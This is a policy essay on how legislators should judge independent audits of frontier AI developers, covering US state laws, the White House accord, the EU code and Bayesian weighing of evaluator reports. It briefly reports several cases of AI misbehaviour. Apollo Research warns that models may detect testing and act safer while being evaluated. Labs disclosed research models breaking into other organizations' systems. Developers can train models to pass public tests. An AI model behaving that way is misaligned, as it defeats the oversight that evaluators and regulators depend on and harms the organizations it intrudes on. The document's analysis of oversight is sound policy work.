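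California's other law lets the same agency designate some auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). The agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), it must consider whether an applicant has "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. That phrase leaves out financial dependence. A separate criterion covers financial relationships that affect an IVO's judgment, but it allows the assessed company to pay the IVO at market rates. An IVO that earned nearly all its income from one developer could therefore qualify if it persuaded the agency that the money didn't affect its judgment. Each year, IVOs must report any funding changes that bear on their independence, and the agency can suspend an IVO over a conflict of interest.

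Engineers from competing AI companies will join AI safety experts on the working groups that help develop the criteria. The engineers know what a verifier would need to see, but they also have a reason to prefer criteria that their employers can meet easily.

An early draft of SB 813 would have given developers much more reason to shop for a lenient verifier. According to a digest of that draft in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model injured somebody, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't settle it. The change was probably an improvement, because legal privileges of this kind had made even inaccurate credit ratings worth buying.

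### Other states and Congress

Connecticut's *Public Act No. 26-100* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) creates a pilot program for independent verification organizations (IVOs). The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five organizations, and a policy research institute will then evaluate the pilot, according to an official analysis (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, describes the program as voluntary. The evaluation could be valuable to other states because IVOs have no track record yet.

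Kalkar and colleagues list several other efforts. Virginia has asked a state commission to study whether IVOs would be useful. An Ohio bill would create a voluntary license for organizations that can show they are independent of the AI industry. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an IVO licensed through the Department of Commerce. The other federal proposal, a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would make CAISI, the government's own testing center, responsible for most of the licensing. Both federal measures were still proposals in November 2026.

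Either federal plan would put someone in charge of checking the auditors, which Illinois hasn't done. Illinois also lets a developer follow a federal rule in place of part of the state law if the rule requires independent audits and Illinois officials accept it as substantially equivalent.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" was President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Duball described a four-point plan focused on independent audits and "robust internal controls", and concluded that the United States would stick with self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner,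 Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

On December 6, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the AI labs would hire outside auditors by December 31. The labs set January dates for control standards and board reviews, so they plan to hire auditors before the standards are due. With so little time, they may find it easiest to hire firms they already work with.

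Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. The accord is voluntary for now, so it seems unlikely to count as a federal requirement that could replace the Illinois audits.

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, thinks the accord has a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as *Fortune* disclosed above the article, and would probably gain if companies had to use accredited firms. Her question is still a good one, because a voluntary accord gives no agency legal power over an auditor.

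### The European code

Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice to help show that they comply with its AI Act. The code requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted by Charnock and colleagues). It excuses a company that looks for a suitable evaluator and can't find one, which matters because there are so few.

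The code also calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code doesn't specify what this means in practice, and that evaluators often get limited access, information and time. A company might therefore consider a few days with a nearly finished model appropriate, while an evaluator who needs to see how the company trained it would disagree.

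| Rule | Who must have an audit or evaluation | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | What independence means | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with revenue over $500 million, yearly from 2028 | The developer | The developer | No "financial interest" in either direction; pay not tied to results | No one in particular |
| California AB 1405 | No one, but auditors must register from 2029 | The client | Usually the client | No interest or relationship likely to impair objectivity; no job talks during the audit | A state agency, after a complaint; the accountancy board for accountants |
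| California SB 813 | No one | The company that wants an assessment | The assessed company may | No "operational or management dependence"; pay not tied to results | A state agency, which can suspend a designation |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign, with some exceptions | The company | Presumably the company | "Independent external evaluators" | No separate body for evaluators |
| White House accord | Six companies, by promise | Each company | Presumably each company | No legally binding definition | No one with legal power |

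### Standards from evaluators and researchers

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets the conditions under which its members do third-party evaluations. It covers the access an evaluator needs, forbids pay that depends on the results, and requires people who own equity in the developer to recuse themselves. The recusal rule fills a gap in the Illinois Act, which bars the audit firm from having a financial interest in the developer but doesn't expressly stop the firm's employees from owning the developer's shares. Employees who do would only have to disclose the conflict.

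Brundage and colleagues propose a more ambitious system with four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At the first level, which the researchers consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. At the second, auditors see more private information, take less on trust and look at the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The researchers recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and say the leading developers should reach the second soon. The third and fourth levels aren't feasible yet.

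Labels like these would help with the Illinois audits. Auditors there have to describe their methods but don't have to state how much assurance those methods provide, so a legislator might give a review of company documents the same weight as a months-long investigation.

The paper also proposes stricter independence rules than either state has adopted. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a favorable auditor. People would have to wait before moving from a developer to an auditor or the reverse, whereas California requires a wait only for those coming from the developer. The researchers also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

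Another proposal is that an audit's conclusions should expire as soon as the assumptions behind them stop being true. This would matter in Illinois, where audits are yearly, because a developer that releases a model every two months would release about six between audits.

Many of the paper's authors come from organizations that could gain from more auditing, including METR, Apollo Research, the AI Underwriting Company and UL Solutions. Authors did not have to endorse every claim. Their interests are a reason for caution about how much auditing they recommend, but the waiting periods and disclosure rules would constrain their organizations too.

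### Would the rules have stopped anything?

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that some evaluators take developers' money. Illinois and California both allow this if the pay doesn't depend on the results, and OpenAI says it already meets that condition. Banning pay that depends on the results will therefore probably change very little about what developers and evaluators do now.

Suppose Anthropic hired Accenture, its business partner, for its first mandatory audit in 2028. AB 1405 refers to business relationships, so a California regulator could reasonably reject the arrangement. But Illinois has only its "financial interest" rule, which doesn't define the term. If it means ownership, Accenture could do the audit unless one company owned part of the other. AB 1405 doesn't cover Accenture's current work inside Anthropic unless that work is needed to comply with state law.

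The Illinois rule would stop Anthropic from hiring Goodfire as an auditor if Anthropic still owns its stake in Goodfire. OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, could still hire Goodfire under the rule, and it also seems to allow OpenAI to hire Irregular, because Sequoia, an investor in both, is neither the developer nor the auditor.

In another way, the Illinois rule may be too strict. It sets no minimum stake, and an audit firm with money in an ordinary index fund probably owns a little of Google's parent company and of Meta. Read literally, the rule would bar both developers from hiring that firm. Officials will presumably ignore such tiny stakes, but then they'll have to set a limit.

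In an audit covered by California's ban on job talks, the METR team member who discussed a job with Anthropic would have had to stop the talks or leave the audit. But METR's assessment was voluntary, so the law wouldn't have applied even if it had been in force.

None of the rules in the table would have stopped Anthropic from removing most of METR's best evidence. Illinois explicitly lets developers redact trade secrets, and most of that evidence probably qualified.

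### What happens after a finding?

An independent auditor may have little effect if the developer can ignore its findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examines how often developers publicly respond to findings. It covers 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identifies 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

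They classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could be a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks. Of those 211 findings, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. They then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to have publicly documented the response and explicitly attributed it to the finding. For 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%, they found none.

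Developers may have acted on some of the 86% of findings counted as having no response, since these include any problem that a company fixed privately or announced a fix for without crediting the evaluator. A company may have a good reason to keep quiet, for example if describing a weakness would help attackers exploit it in other models. If companies had quietly fixed the problems in half of these 154 findings, they would have acted on 102 of the 179, or 57%. However, the 25 documented responses were counted whether or not they worked.

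The study is better evidence about what outsiders can verify. A legislator who reads that a model has a serious weakness usually cannot find out from public documents whether the company fixed it. Governments seldom followed up. The researchers found some sign that policymakers had used 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The study also compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. It concludes that AI companies would respond more consistently if evaluation came with formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, as it does in some of those industries. For example, when the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board sends the Secretary of Transportation a safety recommendation, the Secretary has 90 days to answer in writing and must give reasons for any refusal. The board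 can't force anyone to adopt its advice, but the public learns whether the government accepted it.

The Illinois Act imposes no such duty. If an auditor finds that a company has departed from the Act's requirements, the report must include any recommendations for improvement, but the company only has to publish the redacted report. It can be fined for breaking its own safety framework, which gives it a reason to fix some of the problems. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer publish a plan stating which recommendations it will adopt, followed by regular progress reports. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the developer's board, and to a government body if other safeguards failed.

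Stephen Casper, listed first on the Belfer study, also co-wrote both of Charnock's papers and the one by Brundage and colleagues. The four papers' recommendations can still be right, but a legislator should give their agreement less weight than agreement among four independent papers.

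## How should a policymaker weigh a particular report?

Illinois won't require audits until 2028, and California's register of AI auditors won't bind anyone until 2029. For now, legislators and regulators have to vet most reports themselves, often in a hurry and without a scientist on staff.

It helps to work out what a report's evidence can show before asking who wrote it. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests asking of any AI evaluation what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. In one of Batalis's examples, a paper reports that a treatment suppresses the production of a protein, on the evidence that treated cells contain less of it. But the cells might instead be destroying the protein faster. Similarly, testers who spend two days failing to get a model to plan a cyberattack have measured what they could achieve in two days. Their result doesn't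 support a press release's claim that "the model is safe", however independent they were.

### Ten questions to ask

Once the claim is clear, these questions help a policymaker decide how far to trust it.

| Question | Document that answers it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who chose the evaluator, and who can drop it? | The contract or letter of engagement | An evaluator who hopes for the next job has a reason to please whoever awards it |
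| 2. Who paid, and what share of the author's income have they supplied over the past three years? | The author's accounts and donor list | A small nonprofit can't easily replace half its budget |
| 3. Who could edit, delay or block the report? | The contract's publication clause and the report's statement on redactions | Readers never see a report that a developer blocked |
| 4. Who set the topics, deadline and access? | The test plan and any list of refused requests | Sound tests of the wrong danger can still reassure people |
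| 5. Does anyone on the team, or their spouse, own shares in the developer or a rival, or hope to work there? | A signed declaration from each person | Credit analysts overrated companies they later joined |
| 6. What else does the author sell to the developer? | Partnership announcements and the accounts of the whole corporate group | A harsh report may cost the author far more than the evaluation fee |
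| 7. Who would gain from the rule the report recommends? | The proposal, read beside the products and plans of the author and its donors | People can honestly overestimate the need for what they supply |
| 8. Has the author published findings that its payers or supporters disliked? | Earlier reports and the responses to them | Past candor is some evidence of how the author behaves under pressure |
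| 9. Can outsiders check the work? | Published methods, data and code, or a second expert's review | Readers needn't take on trust what they can check |
| 10. Who can punish the author for careless or dishonest work? | A license, a register entry or a professional code | An author with a license to lose has more reason to be careful |

The questions about who chose and who paid the evaluator come first because the Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that choice and payment matter, at least when combined with re-checks. The same audit firms reported more truthfully at plants that could neither choose nor pay them. The question about punishment comes last because hardly anyone can yet penalize an AI evaluator, so the answer is usually the same for every report. If outsiders can check all the important work, though, the other nine questions matter much less.

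The questions change slightly for a policy paper. The first becomes whether a donor created the organization or could close it. The fourth becomes whether a donor proposed the subject, since think tanks don't get access to models.

Authors will leave some questions unanswered. Where they do, staff should assume a conflict of ordinary size, because otherwise the most secretive organization would look the most independent. Staff should use the answers to estimate which way the report might be wrong, and by how much. They shouldn't add the answers up into a score, because a developer's power to block a report could outweigh nine good answers.

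### What should rule a report out?

Most conflicts are reasons to discount a report. A few should stop a law from relying on it, meaning that the report can't have a legal effect such as letting a developer release a model or satisfying a duty to have an audit. Three conditions seem serious enough:

- The evaluator's pay depends on the result.
- The developer can block the report or change its conclusions.
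- The evaluator, or someone working on the evaluation, owns shares in the developer.

An honest evaluator can avoid all three without giving up anything it needs for the work, by rewriting a contract, selling shares or taking a person off the team. But it does need ordinary fees and experience in AI safety, and a law that excluded everyone with either would leave very few evaluators. The share rule needs an exception for small holdings in diversified funds, and it shouldn't extend to every donor's investments. A donor's large stake in the developer is a reason to give the report less weight.

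If a developer can veto a report, that should disqualify the report even if the developer never uses the veto. Anthropic could have blocked the October 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but removed nothing. A regulator who accepted reviews on those terms would still never learn about the reviews that developers did block. The reviewers expected later work to have different terms. For its November assessment, METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, although Anthropic could redact the evidence. The same organization can therefore write one report that fails this test and, two weeks later, another that passes.

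A developer that sees a draft before publication has no veto if it can point out mistakes but can't insist on changes. METR sent participating companies a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report* a week before publication, explicitly as notice and not to ask for approval, and made minor edits for accuracy.

A report that fails one of the three conditions can still be useful evidence. If an evaluator who owns shares in a developer reports that the developer's model is dangerous, a regulator should investigate at once. The conditions should stop a developer from using a flattering report to gain a legal advantage, but nobody should use them as an excuse to ignore a warning.

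### How far should one report change a policymaker's mind?

Suppose a model has an estimated 20% chance of being dangerous before anyone tests it. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and 800 harmless. A careful evaluator misses 10% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It gives clean reports to 20 dangerous models and 760 harmless ones, so a model with a clean report has a 2.6% chance of being dangerous (20 in 780). It gives adverse reports to 180 dangerous models and 40 harmless ones, so a model with an adverse report has an 82% chance of being dangerous (180 in 220).

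The same calculation gives very different results for an evaluator that tends to reassure and for one that tends to raise the alarm.

| Evaluator | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged | Chance of danger after a clean report | Chance of danger after an adverse report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10% | 5% | 2.6% | 82% |
| Lenient | 50% | 1% | 11% | 93% |
| Alarm-prone | 5% | 40% | 2% | 37% |

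All the inputs are illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured these rates for a real evaluator. The result also depends heavily on the share of models assumed to be dangerous. If that share were only 5%, an adverse report from the careful evaluator would mean a 49% chance that the model was dangerous.

Policymakers rarely know whether an evaluator is careful or lenient. If they think the two are equally likely after asking the ten questions, a clean report leaves a 7% chance of danger, nearly three times the figure for an evaluator they know to be careful. After an adverse report, the chance is 85%, close to the careful evaluator's 82%. Suspected leniency therefore gives policymakers good reason to doubt a clean report but little reason to doubt an adverse one.

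The choice of evaluator can matter even when everyone is careful. Suppose a developer hires three careful evaluators whose mistakes are unrelated and publishes one clean report if it gets any. A dangerous model then has a 27% chance of producing at least one clean report. A reader who sees that report should put the chance that the model is dangerous at 6.3%, instead of the 2.6% that would apply if the developer had hired only one evaluator. Staff should therefore ask how many evaluations the developer commissioned.

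An evaluator can also miss dangers for reasons unrelated to its independence. Apollo Research (2026) warns that some models can tell when they are being tested and behave more safely, so a deceptive model could appear harmless. If this raised the careful evaluator's miss rate from 10% to 50%, its clean report would leave a 12% chance of danger, slightly more than the lenient evaluator's would. Apollo concludes that evaluators need deeper access to models, which would benefit Apollo, but the problem is real whoever does the testing.

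### Findings that go against the author's leaning

An adverse report from the lenient evaluator is the most alarming result in the table. This evaluator flags only 8 of the 800 harmless models, so when it flags a model, it is probably right. A clean report from the alarm-prone evaluator is the most reassuring, because that evaluator misses only 10 of the 200 dangerous models.

The same reasoning applies to policy papers. If a trade association concedes that a safety rule would cost its members little, a legislator can give that more weight than the same estimate from the rule's supporters. A report that current models lack a feared ability deserves more weight when it comes from a group that campaigns against advanced AI than when it comes from a developer.

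A finding that goes against an organization's leaning deserves extra weight only if the organization risked losing something by publishing it, such as money, access or its supporters' goodwill. The leaning can be hard to identify. An evaluator may depend on a developer for access while its donors fear AI, so almost any finding will please one of them. An organization that knows readers give extra weight to such findings could also publish a few mild criticisms to gain trust.

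METR published a useful example in May 2026, in its original review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate. It thought a survey of how people used the model showed little about overall risk, partly because the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

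METR's review must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, which METR depends on for access, so it should count as evidence of METR's independence. It should count for less than a finding of high risk would have, because Anthropic still got the overall conclusion it wanted.

### Why five reports can count as one and a half

A legislator may receive five reports that reach the same conclusion. If one funder supports all the authors, they may have chosen similar tests, consulted the same experts and made the same mistakes. If the errors in every pair of *n* reports have correlation *r*, the average of the reports is only as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) reports with uncorrelated errors.

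If the errors in five reports have an illustrative correlation of 0.6, the five count as 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent reports. Adding more hardly helps, since even a hundred would count as fewer than 1.7. Two reports whose errors are unrelated count as two, so they are worth more than any number of reports with that correlation.

The formula applies to averages of numerical estimates and is only a rough guide for yes-or-no findings, but it makes a large difference. Five clean reports from lenient evaluators would lower the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to below 1% if their errors were unrelated, but only to about 8% if they count as 1.5 independent reports. The same discount applies to warnings. Five adverse reports from alarm-prone evaluators would mean a 95% chance of danger if their errors were unrelated, but only about 47% if they count as 1.5.

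A shared funder alone doesn't make the correlation 0.6. If the five groups each built their own tests and ran them on the model separately, their errors may be only weakly related. If they all reanalyzed one set of results from a developer, their errors may be closely related even if their funders are different. Staff should therefore compare methods and data as well as donor lists. If staff can't tell how related the reports are, they could look for one from a quite different source, perhaps an academic group abroad with no common donor, before collecting more from the same circle.

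### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR estimated in its November assessment that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The assessment seems to meet the conditions for legal reliance. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny, and was able to publish its main conclusions. A regulator would still want a signed statement about shareholdings from everyone on the team.

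A policymaker also has several reasons to give the report less weight. Anthropic could end METR's access, dropped one planned check, and offered a job to a member of the team. Gyges argued in September that METR had too few staff to be a meaningful check on Anthropic, and a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people is certainly small for a company that size. No professional body could discipline METR for careless work. However, METR's record of publishing unwelcome findings and its unusually full account of the pressures on it count in the report's favor.

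A finding deserves extra weight when it goes against its author's leaning. METR's finding that AI progress has sped up doesn't meet that test, because many people at METR worry about rapid progress and the finding is close to what they might have expected. METR also agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. That conclusion is less alarming than METR's staff might have expected, but it suits Anthropic, which controls their access to the models.

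Batalis's two questions narrow the claim further. METR estimated improvement on well-specified tasks, so its estimate doesn't establish that AI is improving twice as fast at everything. Brinsa adds that most, but apparently not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment agreed with the estimate.

A legislator can reasonably use the assessment to argue that progress at Anthropic has probably accelerated and that governments may have less time to prepare than they thought. Writing the figure of two into a law would be unwise, because METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 and outsiders can't examine most of the best evidence. A legislator who needs a firmer number could ask for a government expert to read the redacted material and say publicly whether it supports METR's estimate.

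### Accenture's work for Anthropic

Staff can apply most of the questions to Accenture before it publishes anything, because the answers depend on its contract and its other business. Anthropic chose Accenture and pays it. The two companies were already business partners under an agreement Anthropic announced nine months before the evaluation deal. When Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, it said there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

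Accenture does better when judged by how much of its income comes from the contract, because it could survive without that money. But a harsh report could also cost it other business, so it could lose more than the fee.

Whether a law should rely on Accenture's reports at all may depend on the publication clause. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms. If this lets Anthropic block an Accenture report or change its conclusions, the report shouldn't count toward any legal duty. If Anthropic can only remove trade secrets, and Accenture can disclose when that happens, the report could count, but with greatly reduced weight.

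Without better information, a policymaker should read a clean Accenture report much as they would read one from the lenient evaluator in the table. That might be unfair to the evaluators, who may be excellent. Accenture and Anthropic could make such a report much more credible by publishing the contract, letting someone else approve the test plan, and keeping the evaluators' pay and promotion separate from sales of Claude. An adverse report from Accenture would be hard to dismiss, because the firm would be risking a large commercial relationship to publish it.

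### AVERI's paper on auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the paper led by AVERI's founder, is mostly recommendations, so no miss rate or false alarm rate applies to it. A reader can instead separate the claims anyone could check from the proposals that rest on the authors' judgment.

Brundage and colleagues found that no full audit of a frontier developer existed at the end of 2025. A legislator can accept this finding until someone produces such an audit.

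A policymaker has reason to be more cautious about some of the recommendations. The paper proposes that governments build AI auditing into public procurement, particularly in health and defense, and clarify how insurance treats AI risks (Brundage and colleagues). Both proposals could bring customers to the AI Underwriting Company, one of AVERI's donors.

The Decoder reported that AVERI had also received donations from employees at leading AI companies, whom Brundage described as people who "know where the bodies are buried". These employees may be acting against their financial interests by funding more scrutiny of their own industry, which is a reason to take their concern seriously. But compulsory audits could also help their employers, because the largest developers can afford audits more easily than smaller competitors can.

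The paper has more than 30 authors, but a legislator can still count it as only one report, especially since authors didn't have to endorse every claim. A committee considering the procurement proposal could ask a hospital system or a defense buyer with nothing to sell what the audits would cost and whether they would change any purchases. The argument that audits should come with different levels of assurance doesn't need this outside check, because readers can follow the reasoning themselves.

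### Is checkable evidence better than a trusted judge?

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, thinks people have started arguing too soon about who should verify developers' safety claims. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains that most of these claims are too vague to verify or disprove. Scientists also have no settled way to measure whether an advanced model would try to escape human control. Cotra would rather have evaluators investigate the way scientists do, by forming hypotheses, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as they can.

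If readers could see the evidence, they would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they could disagree with the evaluators' judgment on hard questions. Cotra argues that this would also make it easier to tell which evaluators are competent, and harder for a developer to get away with hiring an overly friendly one. Scientists outside the companies could join the debate too. They could be harmed if AI escaped human control, and they have less to gain than company employees from developing it quickly.

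The title of a Brookings article, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, makes a related distinction. An evaluator that spends months inside a developer may publish a conclusion that readers can't test, while one with only ordinary outside access may publish every prompt and result. The first probably knows more, but the second gives readers more evidence to judge for themselves.

Other experts ask for similar openness. Manheim says in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that readers need to know exactly what an evaluator did, how, and with what outputs before they can usefully interpret the results. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), an international network of government institutes recommends that evaluators provide enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use the results.

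Cotra is right that checkable evidence is better when it is available. Legislators don't have to check it themselves, because outside experts can. If ten experts each independently have a 20% chance of noticing a particular mistake, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. A developer or donor would also find it much harder to influence ten scattered academics than one evaluator.

The most important evidence is often the hardest to get. Holz points out in *Who checks what AI can do?* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that research models had broken into other organizations' systems, and that nobody outside the labs could have discovered or reproduced what happened. Cotra acknowledges these limits too. METR's Hugging Face report described its methods but left out the prompts and code it used. Six weeks after Cotra's article, METR published its assessment of Anthropic without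 most of its best evidence.

Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, compares those break-ins with new mathematical results from an OpenAI system. The results came with proofs that others could check, so mathematicians didn't have to trust OpenAI. Taylor wants AI systems to face public, standardized tests that include formal reasoning checks. Taylor runs the AI company Axiomatic AI, so a legislator should ask whether it would sell tools for such tests, but the comparison is a good one.

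Checkable evidence reduces how much readers have to trust an evaluator, but for claims about unreleased models and internal safeguards they will still have to trust someone. A claim that a company monitors all its internal AI agents can't be checked on the page like a proof, because it depends on what happens inside the company every day. Developers can also train models to pass public tests, and published data don't show which tests an evaluator decided not to run.

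When evidence has to stay secret, a second evaluator with different funding could read it and report whether it supports the first evaluator's conclusion. The developer should not choose the second evaluator. Readers would still have to rely on the evaluators' judgment, but the two evaluators would have different potential biases.

### Objections

It is usually a mistake to judge an argument by who makes it. If readers can check every step, the author's income is irrelevant. When METR pointed out that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer, anyone with the survey could have confirmed it, so METR's friendships with Anthropic's staff didn't matter. But a statement such as "we looked hard and found nothing" is testimony, and courts let lawyers question witnesses about bias because motives affect how much testimony is worth. The ten questions are for the parts of a report that readers have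 to take on trust.

Another objection is that strict criteria would exclude the only people who understand the subject. That would be a serious loss, since even the lenient evaluator's clean report lowers the estimated chance of danger from 20% to 11%. Manheim similarly argues that imperfect evaluations are far better than policymaking without evidence. Only three conditions should therefore prevent legal reliance on a report, and even a report that fails them is still worth reading. A government that needs a biosecurity expert with ties to a developer can still use that expert if it pays someone else to check the work.

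Organizations will also learn which answers make them look independent. A developer could keep its fees below any threshold by paying through an affiliate, and an evaluator could truthfully answer "no" to a question about current employment while negotiating for a job. Contracts and accounts are harder to manipulate than answers on a form, so staff should ask for the documents and check a few of them closely. They can also add an open question asking what would make an informed outsider trust the report less. An evaluator that leaves out something important will then find it harder to blame the form's wording.

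Policymakers can misuse the questions too, by asking them only about reports they dislike. A senator who favors light regulation might examine every donor to a safety group and none of the donors to a trade association. One safeguard is to have a staff member answer the ten questions before anyone in the office reads the report's conclusion. This works even for the eighth question, about unwelcome findings, because it concerns the author's earlier work.
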